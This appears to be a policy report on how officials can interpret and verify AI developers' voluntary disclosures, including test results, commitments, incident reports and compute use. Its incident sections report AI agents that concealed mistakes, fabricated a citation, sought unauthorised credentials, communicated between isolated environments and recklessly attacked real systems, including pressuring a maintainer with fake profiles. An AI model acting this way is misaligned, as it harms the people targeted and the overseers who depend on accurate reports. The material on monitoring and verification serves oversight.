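Suppose officials object to a release only if they expect a safety score below 40. If every developer is silent, the expected score is 50 and officials don't object to any release. A developer with a score of 90 then has no reason to prove it, and one with a score of 10 can release its model too. Officials could prevent this by treating silence as a failing score. Every developer with a score of 40 or more would then disclose, and those still silent would average 20, which would justify objecting to their releases.

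### Choosing which test to show

A developer that discloses a result may be withholding others. Milgrom considered a seller with many results and a buyer who can take in only a few. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. To do this, the buyer needs to know how many results there are. For example, if a test is so noisy that any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely on every run, one run averages 50 but the best of nine averages 90.

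Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender that designs its own tests, runs them without anyone else knowing how many, and shows only the results it chooses. Their examples include a company that commissions studies to influence a regulator and a drug company that chooses which of its clinical trials to report. They also work through an example about a product of uncertain quality, which is easy to adapt to an AI model.

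Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and officials approve it if they are at least 75 percent sure it is safe. Safe models always pass the developer's test, and unsafe ones pass 20 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test once, a pass makes the model 83 percent likely to be safe. But suppose half of developers have time for one run, a quarter for two, an eighth for three and so on, and each shows officials a pass if it gets one. An unsafe model then gets at least one pass a third of the time, so a pass makes the model only 75 percent likely to be safe, the minimum for approval.

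Officials who know these odds aren't fooled, but they still approve the model. In practice nobody gives them the odds, and if they take the pass at face value, they will be overconfident. Arieli and Stewart's main result is that, under fairly general conditions, the sender does as well as if it had committed in advance to revealing the result of a test it designed. In the example, the developer gets a third of unsafe models approved either way. Requiring it to publish every result would therefore not protect officials if it could respond by choosing an easier test.

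### Are people suspicious enough?

Each of these arguments assumes that the receiver thinks carefully about why someone might be silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed a higher number, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. If unravelling worked fully, senders would show every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank report.

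Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of blanks unless they received repeated feedback. For example, if a receiver treats a blank as an average number and guesses 3, a sender with a 2 profits by saying nothing.

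Officials at a testing institute have more time and expertise than participants in an experiment. But they get very little of the feedback those participants needed, because they seldom find out what a silent developer knew. They also have few cases to learn from, since there are only a few frontier developers and each releases a few major models a year. They too would probably give silent developers too much credit.

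### Three silences in AI

**A missing test result.** Suppose a developer's report on a new model includes no test result on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer published that result for its previous model, or promised the test in its safety framework, it almost certainly has the result for this one. The 99 percent row of the table is then a reasonable guide, and an official should expect that the result is bad or that disclosing it has unusually large drawbacks. If outside researchers invented the test last month, the 50 percent row may be closer, and most silent developers will have no result to disclose.

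A developer that omits its compute figure can hardly claim not to know roughly what it is, since it owns the chips or pays the bills. Smith makes a similar point about managers who clearly have the information: the cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation for their silence. Disclosing compute can have a real cost, because rivals who saw a low figure for a capable model would learn that they could build one cheaply too. Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which end of the scale is good news, and a developer may want to look small to regulators and large to investors. An official can conclude that the developer prefers not to give the figure, but not whether it is high or low.

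If a developer gives a test result to the US Commerce Department's testing centre but not to UK AISI, British officials can infer little from not having it unless they know it exists. If they do know, they can rule out the explanation that the developer never ran the test. The remaining explanations are a bad result, a legal or security obstacle, or a difference in what the two governments would do with the result. For example, a model's high score on a hacking test might win the developer a defence contract in one country and delay the model's release in the other. The two bodies could help each other by sharing which tests they have results for, without sharing the results.

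### Templates and registration

Officials can make silence easier to interpret by having every developer fill in the same template about the same tests. For each test, the developer gives the result, says it ran the test but is withholding the result, or says it did not run the test. A developer that wants to hide a bad result by passing the model off as untested must then falsely write "not run". Penalties for false statements can apply to that answer, whereas they couldn't apply to an omission.

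Registration helps officials track how many tests a developer runs. Before running a test, the developer tells officials which test it will use, on which version of the model, how many attempts it will make and when it will report. If the date passes without a result, officials know the developer either abandoned the test or is withholding the outcome. A developer could still practise in private and register only the tests it expects to pass. The template should therefore include the total number of runs, including unregistered ones. Lying about that number would be risky, because the engineers who ran the tests would know.

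Officials need to control both the test and the number of runs, because registration alone leaves the developer free to choose an easy test. In the example from Arieli and Stewart, a developer limited to one registered run could switch to a test that unsafe models pass a third of the time, and officials would be no better off. If the template fixes the harder test and allows only one run, unsafe models pass 20 percent of the time.

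A strict template can reduce disclosure when reporting is voluntary. In a theoretical model by Beyer and Dye, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a manager has two pieces of relevant information. If a rule against half-truths forces the manager to disclose both or neither, the firm may disclose nothing. Similarly, a developer might decline to fill in a template that accepts only complete answers. If the developer can mark individual results as withheld, officials still get the other answers and can see which results are missing.

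### What a developer can fairly object to

The calculations assume that developers care only about looking safe. Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than such models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. Some AI developers have also reported their own incidents. The thresholds of 41 and 24 therefore illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any company.

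A developer can also say it withheld a result because the details would help an attacker. That may well be true, and officials can't dismiss it just because a careless developer would give the same excuse. They can ask for the score without the method, or ask that a trusted examiner be allowed to read the full result in a secure room. A developer that refuses both has a weaker case for withholding the result.

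A developer may even withhold good news. Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To (2005) showed in *False Modesty* that publishing a favourable fact can look bad when the receiver has some information of its own, because the weakest senders who can claim the fact are the most eager to do so. They tested this on academics' use of titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A leading developer might similarly not mention passing an easy test that every serious rival passes. Harbaugh and To found that requiring disclosure can help senders who stay silent for this reason. A template could also help, since a developer answering a standard question doesn't seem to be boasting.

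The fairest complaint about treating silence as bad news is probably that developers may not have been warned. A developer has little reason to fill in a blank if it doesn't know the blank will count against it, so officials who assume the worst may punish a company for a misunderstanding. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". Officials could also help developers understand it by publishing, along with the template, how they will interpret each kind of blank.

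## Have developers' earlier promises and reports to governments held up?

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards came with no template, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a group of academics, Wang, Huang and colleagues, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence of doing what the indicator describes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two members of the group scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. The commitments' vague wording caused much of the disagreement.

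On average, companies earned 53 percent of the points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent. The gap matches the score of one company, Palantir, which is among the eleven zeros in the text but has full marks in the table of scores.) Every company described what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

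### What a zero means

A zero means that the authors found no public evidence, and a company can keep a promise without publishing any. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have had good reason to say little about weight security. Officials therefore can't tell from the study how many promises the companies broke.

This limit matters most for the commitment to share information, which the authors scored with four indicators.

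| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 |

The last indicator covered only information that was not already public. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but earned no point for sharing with governments. A company also had to disclose publicly that it was sharing information privately, so one that sent officials a confidential report every month and never mentioned it would earn no point. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies to earn the point, did so because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. These agreements are good evidence that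 the institute had access to the models, but not of what the companies told it.

Officials at the receiving agency can judge this record better than the academics can. They can check their own files to see which companies have written to them, though they still don't know what those companies left out.

A point awarded to a company can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate sound or images received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against those steps. They could not establish whether a company had changed anything because of its promise, and many would presumably have described their models' abilities anyway.

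The study's count of companies sharing with governments is now out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, which would probably raise the count from two to four by the same standard.

### Seoul and the G7

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the next major AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they did. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had released frameworks, that Google DeepMind had updated its own, and that OpenAI had reported on its progress. Anthropic already had one. These are eight of the 16 signatories, though Wildeford offered his list only as examples.

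A good number of companies published the frameworks they had promised, roughly on time. They also made a harder promise, to act if a model came near a risk they had called intolerable. Officials can't tell whether a model has come near that risk without the company's test results, and even a company that published its framework on time could test so lightly that no model ever appeared to reach the threshold.

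The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a code of conduct for AI developers with 11 commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed it as they signed the White House commitments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire based on the code. The questionnaire has the advantages of any shared template, but the companies write the answers themselves, so officials still need other evidence before relying on them.

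### News that came from someone else

Governments can judge developers' reports against what they learn from other sources. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents powered by Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas.

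This incident counts in favour of voluntary testing agreements. The British government had access to the model with its safeguards off, so it could discover the behaviour itself instead of waiting for Anthropic to find and report it. It could also decide what to tell the public.

Two months earlier, Amazon had warned the US government about Anthropic's models. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the warning led to sweeping export controls and that officials also ran their own tests. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Amodei to say the restrictions were coming. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. If they were right, Amazon's warning was accurate but gave officials a distorted picture, because it covered only one company. Before acting on a warning about one developer,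 officials could run the same test on its competitors' models.

### OpenAI's reports

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months that it had not reported before. According to Scripps News, OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials they weren't authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking and reporting such incidents, and pointed out that no industry-wide standard required any of this.

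OpenAI's individual incident reports are unflattering, so they are fairly easy to believe. The total of six is harder to interpret, because OpenAI decided what counted as an incident and which ones to include. A rival that reported twelve might have worse models or might count more carefully. Officials would need to know how many cases OpenAI considered and why it left the others out.

OpenAI was slower to report an incident that directly affected a government. It learned in August that one of its agents had accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the day in August, the delay was between 10 and 40 days, longer than the 72 hours that New York will allow. A company may need time to work out what its agent did, but the government can't start protecting its systems until it knows about the incident.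 An early report marked as provisional would have let the government start sooner and still given OpenAI time to investigate.

A company's leaders may also not know about something their staff have already seen. OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face says that in late May an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models, but that nobody passed on its significance. The company disclosed the break-in on 21 July. If officials had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether anything unusual had happened, the leaders might honestly have given the wrong answer.

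### Anthropic's letter to Congress

Anthropic's reports on its models' break-ins changed considerably within a few weeks. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later it said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the earliest had gone undetected for about three months.

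Anthropic's report gave a reassuring explanation. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

On 10 August, 22 House Democrats sent Anthropic 17 questions and asked it to publish the logs, while 29 sent a separate letter to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, which was the weak point in the company's explanation. One of the questions addressed this by asking whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated beliefs in any other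 way, for example by rerunning the incidents with some details changed.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, quotes this passage. His criticism, which thezvi reproduces, adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back.

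Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs, and he said that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions. It had not said how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, or whether it had told any government about those events. It had also not confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones. By his account, the reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results. (His office sent OpenAI a similar complaint the same day, again about missing logs.)

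Anthropic later published a much fuller assessment, which revised the number of incidents to at least four and changed the explanation. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, including one that showed a break-in from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

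To test the explanation that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in its worst incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real mostly didn't stop it. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual results from the incident without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been reckless. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs.

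That correction refers to the July report, but the letter to Congress had repeated the same reassurance. The letter's sentence may still be literally true, because Anthropic still says it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and "misaligned goals" is narrower than misaligned behaviour. But a member of Congress would probably have taken it to mean that the test environment was at fault, not the model.

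Anthropic also had a reason for caution before it sent the letter. UK AISI had already reported its own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the internet connection in that test was deliberate, so a misconfiguration couldn't explain what the model did.

Anthropic could have made these errors in good faith. It says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. It also published the transcript of the worst incident, along with experiments that undermined its earlier account. In thezvi's summary, Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the letter better. The three break-ins in the first report were real, but the count was too low and the explanation of the cause was too favorable to the model. Officials might reasonably act on an early report that something happened while treating its account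 of why as provisional. They could also ask the developer to say which experiments are still running and to send a correction when the results come in.

Another of Anthropic's assurances held up better. The company had told Casar that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour, and he objected that nobody outside the company could check this. Anthropic later found in tests that the safeguards on one commercial model would have blocked all three original incidents, while a different set, used in its coding product, would have blocked two. These results broadly support the assurance, but Anthropic again ran the tests itself.

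### Bad news in a long document

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed another failure on 14 August, in a periodic Risk Report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most news coverage led instead with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

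The disclosure is credible for the same reason as OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The report came four months after the gap ended, so an official who depended on it would have learned about the missing filters too late to ask for them to be switched on. It was also 186 pages long, so the official might not have noticed them at all. A one-page list of failures at the front of such reports would help.

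### What a changeable promise is worth

Companies can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, but notes that companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few immediate consequences.

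Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, had included a promise to pause if it could not show that the risks were under control. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In a statement, Rep. Foushee, a Democrat, warned that "Congress is watching" and connected reports of weaker safety commitments with pressure from the Department of War, which was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026).

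A promise that a company can withdraw is worth something if the company would lose by withdrawing it. Suppose that a developer would lose 30 units through criticism from officials, customers and staff if it openly withdrew a promise to pause. If it would lose 20 by pausing, it does better to keep its word. If a rival is about to release a stronger model and the developer would lose 100 by pausing, it does better to withdraw the promise. An official can therefore rely on the promise only when the developer would lose less than 30 by pausing. The most dangerous models may well be the most valuable ones, so the developer is likely to withdraw its promise when a pause is most needed.

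Withdrawing a promise openly is still much better than breaking it in secret, because it gives officials a chance to respond. But they have no time to do so if a developer changes its policy on the day it would have had to pause. If the developer has also promised 60 days' notice of any change, officials have two months to negotiate, test the model themselves or seek new powers. The developer could withdraw the promise of notice too, but that would warn officials that it might be about to change its policy.

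Promises can have some effect even after a company drops them. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what similar companies do. A precaution that spread through the industry because of voluntary promises might therefore influence how a court views a company that abandoned it.

A developer's conduct does not always match its promises, either. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge from its policy, but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It also delayed training its next model that autumn. An official who read only the policy would have expected less restraint than the company showed. But without the promise, officials would have had less basis for objecting if Anthropic had decided not to wait.

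A developer's promise to pause if its rivals do may be more believable than the one Anthropic dropped. It is easier to keep, because pausing sets a developer back much less when its rivals pause too, but it achieves nothing if nobody else joins in. To keep such a promise, a developer has to know whether its rivals have stopped training, and officials need to know whether all the developers have.

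## How could a government check a report of compute use?

Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so officials who want to know whether a developer has paused can look for evidence of what its chips are doing. They first need to know which claim they are checking. A report of compute use may contain any of four:

- how many chips the developer owns or rents
- how much compute it used to train one model
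- how much it used for research altogether, including experiments and models it never released
- how it divided its chips between research, training and serving customers

Evidence for one of these claims can be almost useless for checking another. A cloud provider's invoice, for example, shows how many chips a developer rented but not whether it trained anything on them.

### Checking one training run in two ways

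Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with a trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for any given token, since many large models use only part of themselves at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to run the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. The reported run therefore took about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

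That is just under the 10²⁶ threshold, which the run would have reached with 16.7 trillion tokens. Later rounds of training could also push the model over the threshold, so an official should ask how much compute those rounds used.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. The reported run would need about 29,000 such chips to finish in that time.

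If data-centre records show 29,000 chips working for 90 days, the report is probably correct. The two estimates use different evidence, so a developer that invented one figure would also have to alter the records behind the other.

Suppose the developer controls 100,000 such chips. In the same 90 days, the other 71,000 could have performed 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the reported run. They may have been serving customers or training a larger model that the developer hasn't mentioned. The report can be correct and still leave most of the developer's capacity unexplained, so an official has to account for all the chips to judge whether it is complete.

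According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that the declared chips did nothing else significant, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. The chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check, because a developer that cheats would do so where it was least likely to be caught. For example, an official who audits the reported run perfectly but never asks about other sites has learned little about what the developer might be hiding.

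Uncertainty about utilisation makes the accounting harder. The developer could claim that all 100,000 chips worked on the reported run at 12 percent utilisation. That would be slow, but an official couldn't dismiss it outright. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main training of two Chinese companies' models, and much less for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues count an unnecessarily slow workload as one sign of undeclared computing. Officials could ask an engineer who knows the hardware how fast the run should have gone.

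### Why one run says little about total effort

Before a company trains the model it will release, it tests ideas in smaller runs, generates artificial training data and trains models that it later abandons. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated what share of spending on research compute goes to the final training runs.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
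|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. The reported run in the example would take about 62 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million at $2 an hour. If final runs were a tenth of the developer's research spending, the total would be $1.25 billion, and an official who had an accurate figure for the run still couldn't use it to check the other nine-tenths.

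The shares are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Even so, the pattern affects what officials can conclude from a pause. A company that postpones a final run can carry on with most of its research, and Anthropic continued its smaller projects during its six-week delay. An official would need the company's total research compute before and during the delay to know how much it had slowed down.

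### What different kinds of evidence can confirm

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check the work a developer declares and detect work it leaves out. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The framework is for agreements between states, some of which may be determined to cheat. Its technical layers still need substantial research, and many of the devices do not yet exist.

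A government that receives a voluntary report from a company can start with simpler evidence. The table lists the checks roughly in order, from the weakest evidence of what the chips did to the strongest. The checks that officials can use now are mostly the weaker ones.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud invoices | Roughly how many chips a developer has | What the chips did | Prices and suppliers | Yes |
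| Power and site data | That the chips exist and are running | Which models they trained | Locations and capacity | Yes for totals; recognising training is experimental |
| Outside estimates | That a total is plausible | Single runs and recent changes | Few, since they mostly use public or leaked data | Yes, with wide ranges |
| Signed workload logs | That nobody has altered the record of a run | False entries and unlogged runs | Details of code and data | Partly |
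| Partial re-running | That the declared training took place | Other runs | Weights, data and code | On small models |
| Confidentiality-preserving hardware | What monitored chips did | Chips elsewhere | Very few, if it is secure | Only in limited forms |

### Invoices, meters and outside estimates

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so another company has its own record of what they use. If a developer understated its chips to a government, its report wouldn't match the provider's invoices. For companies that own their chips, officials would need other records. Meta buys most of its chips from Nvidia and AMD, so officials could check those companies' sales records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about three-quarters of Google's AI computing power comes from chips Google designs itself. To check those, officials would need records from the factories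 that make them.

Sales figures exceed the number of chips in use because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if chips took three months to install, or about 12 million if they took six. So a developer could honestly report fewer working chips than its suppliers had sold it.

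Officials also have to specify whose chips a report should cover. Cloud companies sell access to developers' models and run those models on their own hardware. Anthropic pays for the compute behind such sales, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25 percent. Two developers could therefore give quite different answers to the same question without either lying.

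Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks, because companies can forge documents. Forgery is riskier for a company when its supplier keeps records of the same transactions. But even a genuine invoice shows only how much computing a developer bought.

Officials can also check that quantity by measuring electricity use. By Epoch AI's figures, 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment can draw about 145 megawatts. The 29,000 in the example would account for 42 megawatts of that, so a meter reading close to 145 would show that most of the other chips were working too. Officials can get such readings from the utility, although a site that generates its own power would need its own meter. They can compare the readings with satellite images or visit the building.

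To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, officials need to know which chips it has. A gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but each GB200 does the work of two and a half H100s, so the GB200s are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Officials also need to know whether the power figure includes cooling and other overheads, because a building's total consumption can be 1.1 to 1.7 times that of its computing equipment.

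OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its reported capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this and other evidence to estimate how much compute five developers had in December 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
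|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI relies mainly on the company's own figure for power, so using it to confirm that figure would be circular. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from reports that the company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though their ranges overlap. A developer would find it fairly hard to distort both kinds of evidence by the same amount, so the match for 2025 is a good reason to believe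 OpenAI's disclosure.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly towards the end of the year, or its chips may have been cheaper. The memo's figure may also be wrong, since OpenAI was describing a rival to its investors. Epoch AI checked the total against a group of Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, which probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents. That is consistent with a total above a million but doesn't show how far above.

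For DeepMind, the main uncertainty is how Google divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and describes parts of the calculation as guesswork. A government could learn a lot from a voluntary report by Google, but outsiders would struggle to check it.

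An official can use these estimates to question an implausible total, as one could have if OpenAI had reported half a million H100 equivalents for December 2025. But a report inside the range may still be badly incomplete. OpenAI's range spans 934,000 chips, enough for 32 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. The estimates are also slow to appear. Epoch AI published these in September 2026, and OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year.

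### Recognising training from its power use

Besides total electricity use, a meter may be able to show whether a data centre is training a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results. The site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, while the power used to answer customers' requests varies much less regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether software could find the cycle in simulated readings from a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

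They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, operators using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well, so the meter could be useful even when it misses some training. However, other work with a regular cycle can set it off, and nobody has yet tested the method on real readings from a large site.

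*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a separate experiment that used real measurements, though from a single chip training a very small model. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training and sometimes missed disguises that were not in those examples. Kimpson instead recorded the electric current while the chip did the work its operator would declare, then looked for anything different. In continuous monitoring, this method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of declared work. It suits voluntary reporting because it starts from the developer's own description. But it needs complete and genuine recordings of the declared work, and it can fail without any outward sign if someone tampers with them.

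These experiments concern how a developer divides its chips between training and other uses, which invoices can't show. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses a different problem, measuring how much hidden computing took place. It treats this as an open question and derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that is consistent with a given power record. Officials could compare such a limit with the size of a training run that would worry them, which would help them judge whether a report is complete.

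### Signed logs and repeated training

A developer can also keep a detailed record of each run and sign it digitally. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record might hold: the data, code and settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The signature ties the record to a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so the developer can't later change an entry or attach the record to a different model without being noticed. Some entries can also be fingerprints, which lets the developer commit to the underlying information without revealing it.

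A signature doesn't show that the entries were true when the developer wrote them. The record would be stronger if the chips produced and signed it themselves. Baker and colleagues explain that a limited form of this exists, but doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined owner. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of related features. A flaw in a chip's design often can't be fixed after the chip is made.

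Officials could test a log by repeating part of the work. They can't simply train the model again and compare the results. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different, equally valid weights. But a short stretch of training is nearly repeatable if it starts from the same saved weights and uses the same data in the same order. Small differences remain because chips may round their sums differently. A check could go like this:

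1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives officials a fingerprint of each saved copy.
2. After training, officials choose some intervals at random.
3. The developer supplies the weights from the start of each chosen interval, along with the data and code.
4. Officials repeat the training and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights as the next saved copy.

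Suppose the run in the example has 10,000 intervals and officials repeat 40. If a tenth of the intervals were false and repeating a false interval always exposed it, officials would have a 98.5 percent chance of finding at least one. The repeats would take 0.4 percent of the original compute, or about ten days on 1,000 chips. If only one interval in a thousand were false, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The method is therefore much better at catching a largely invented run than a small alteration.

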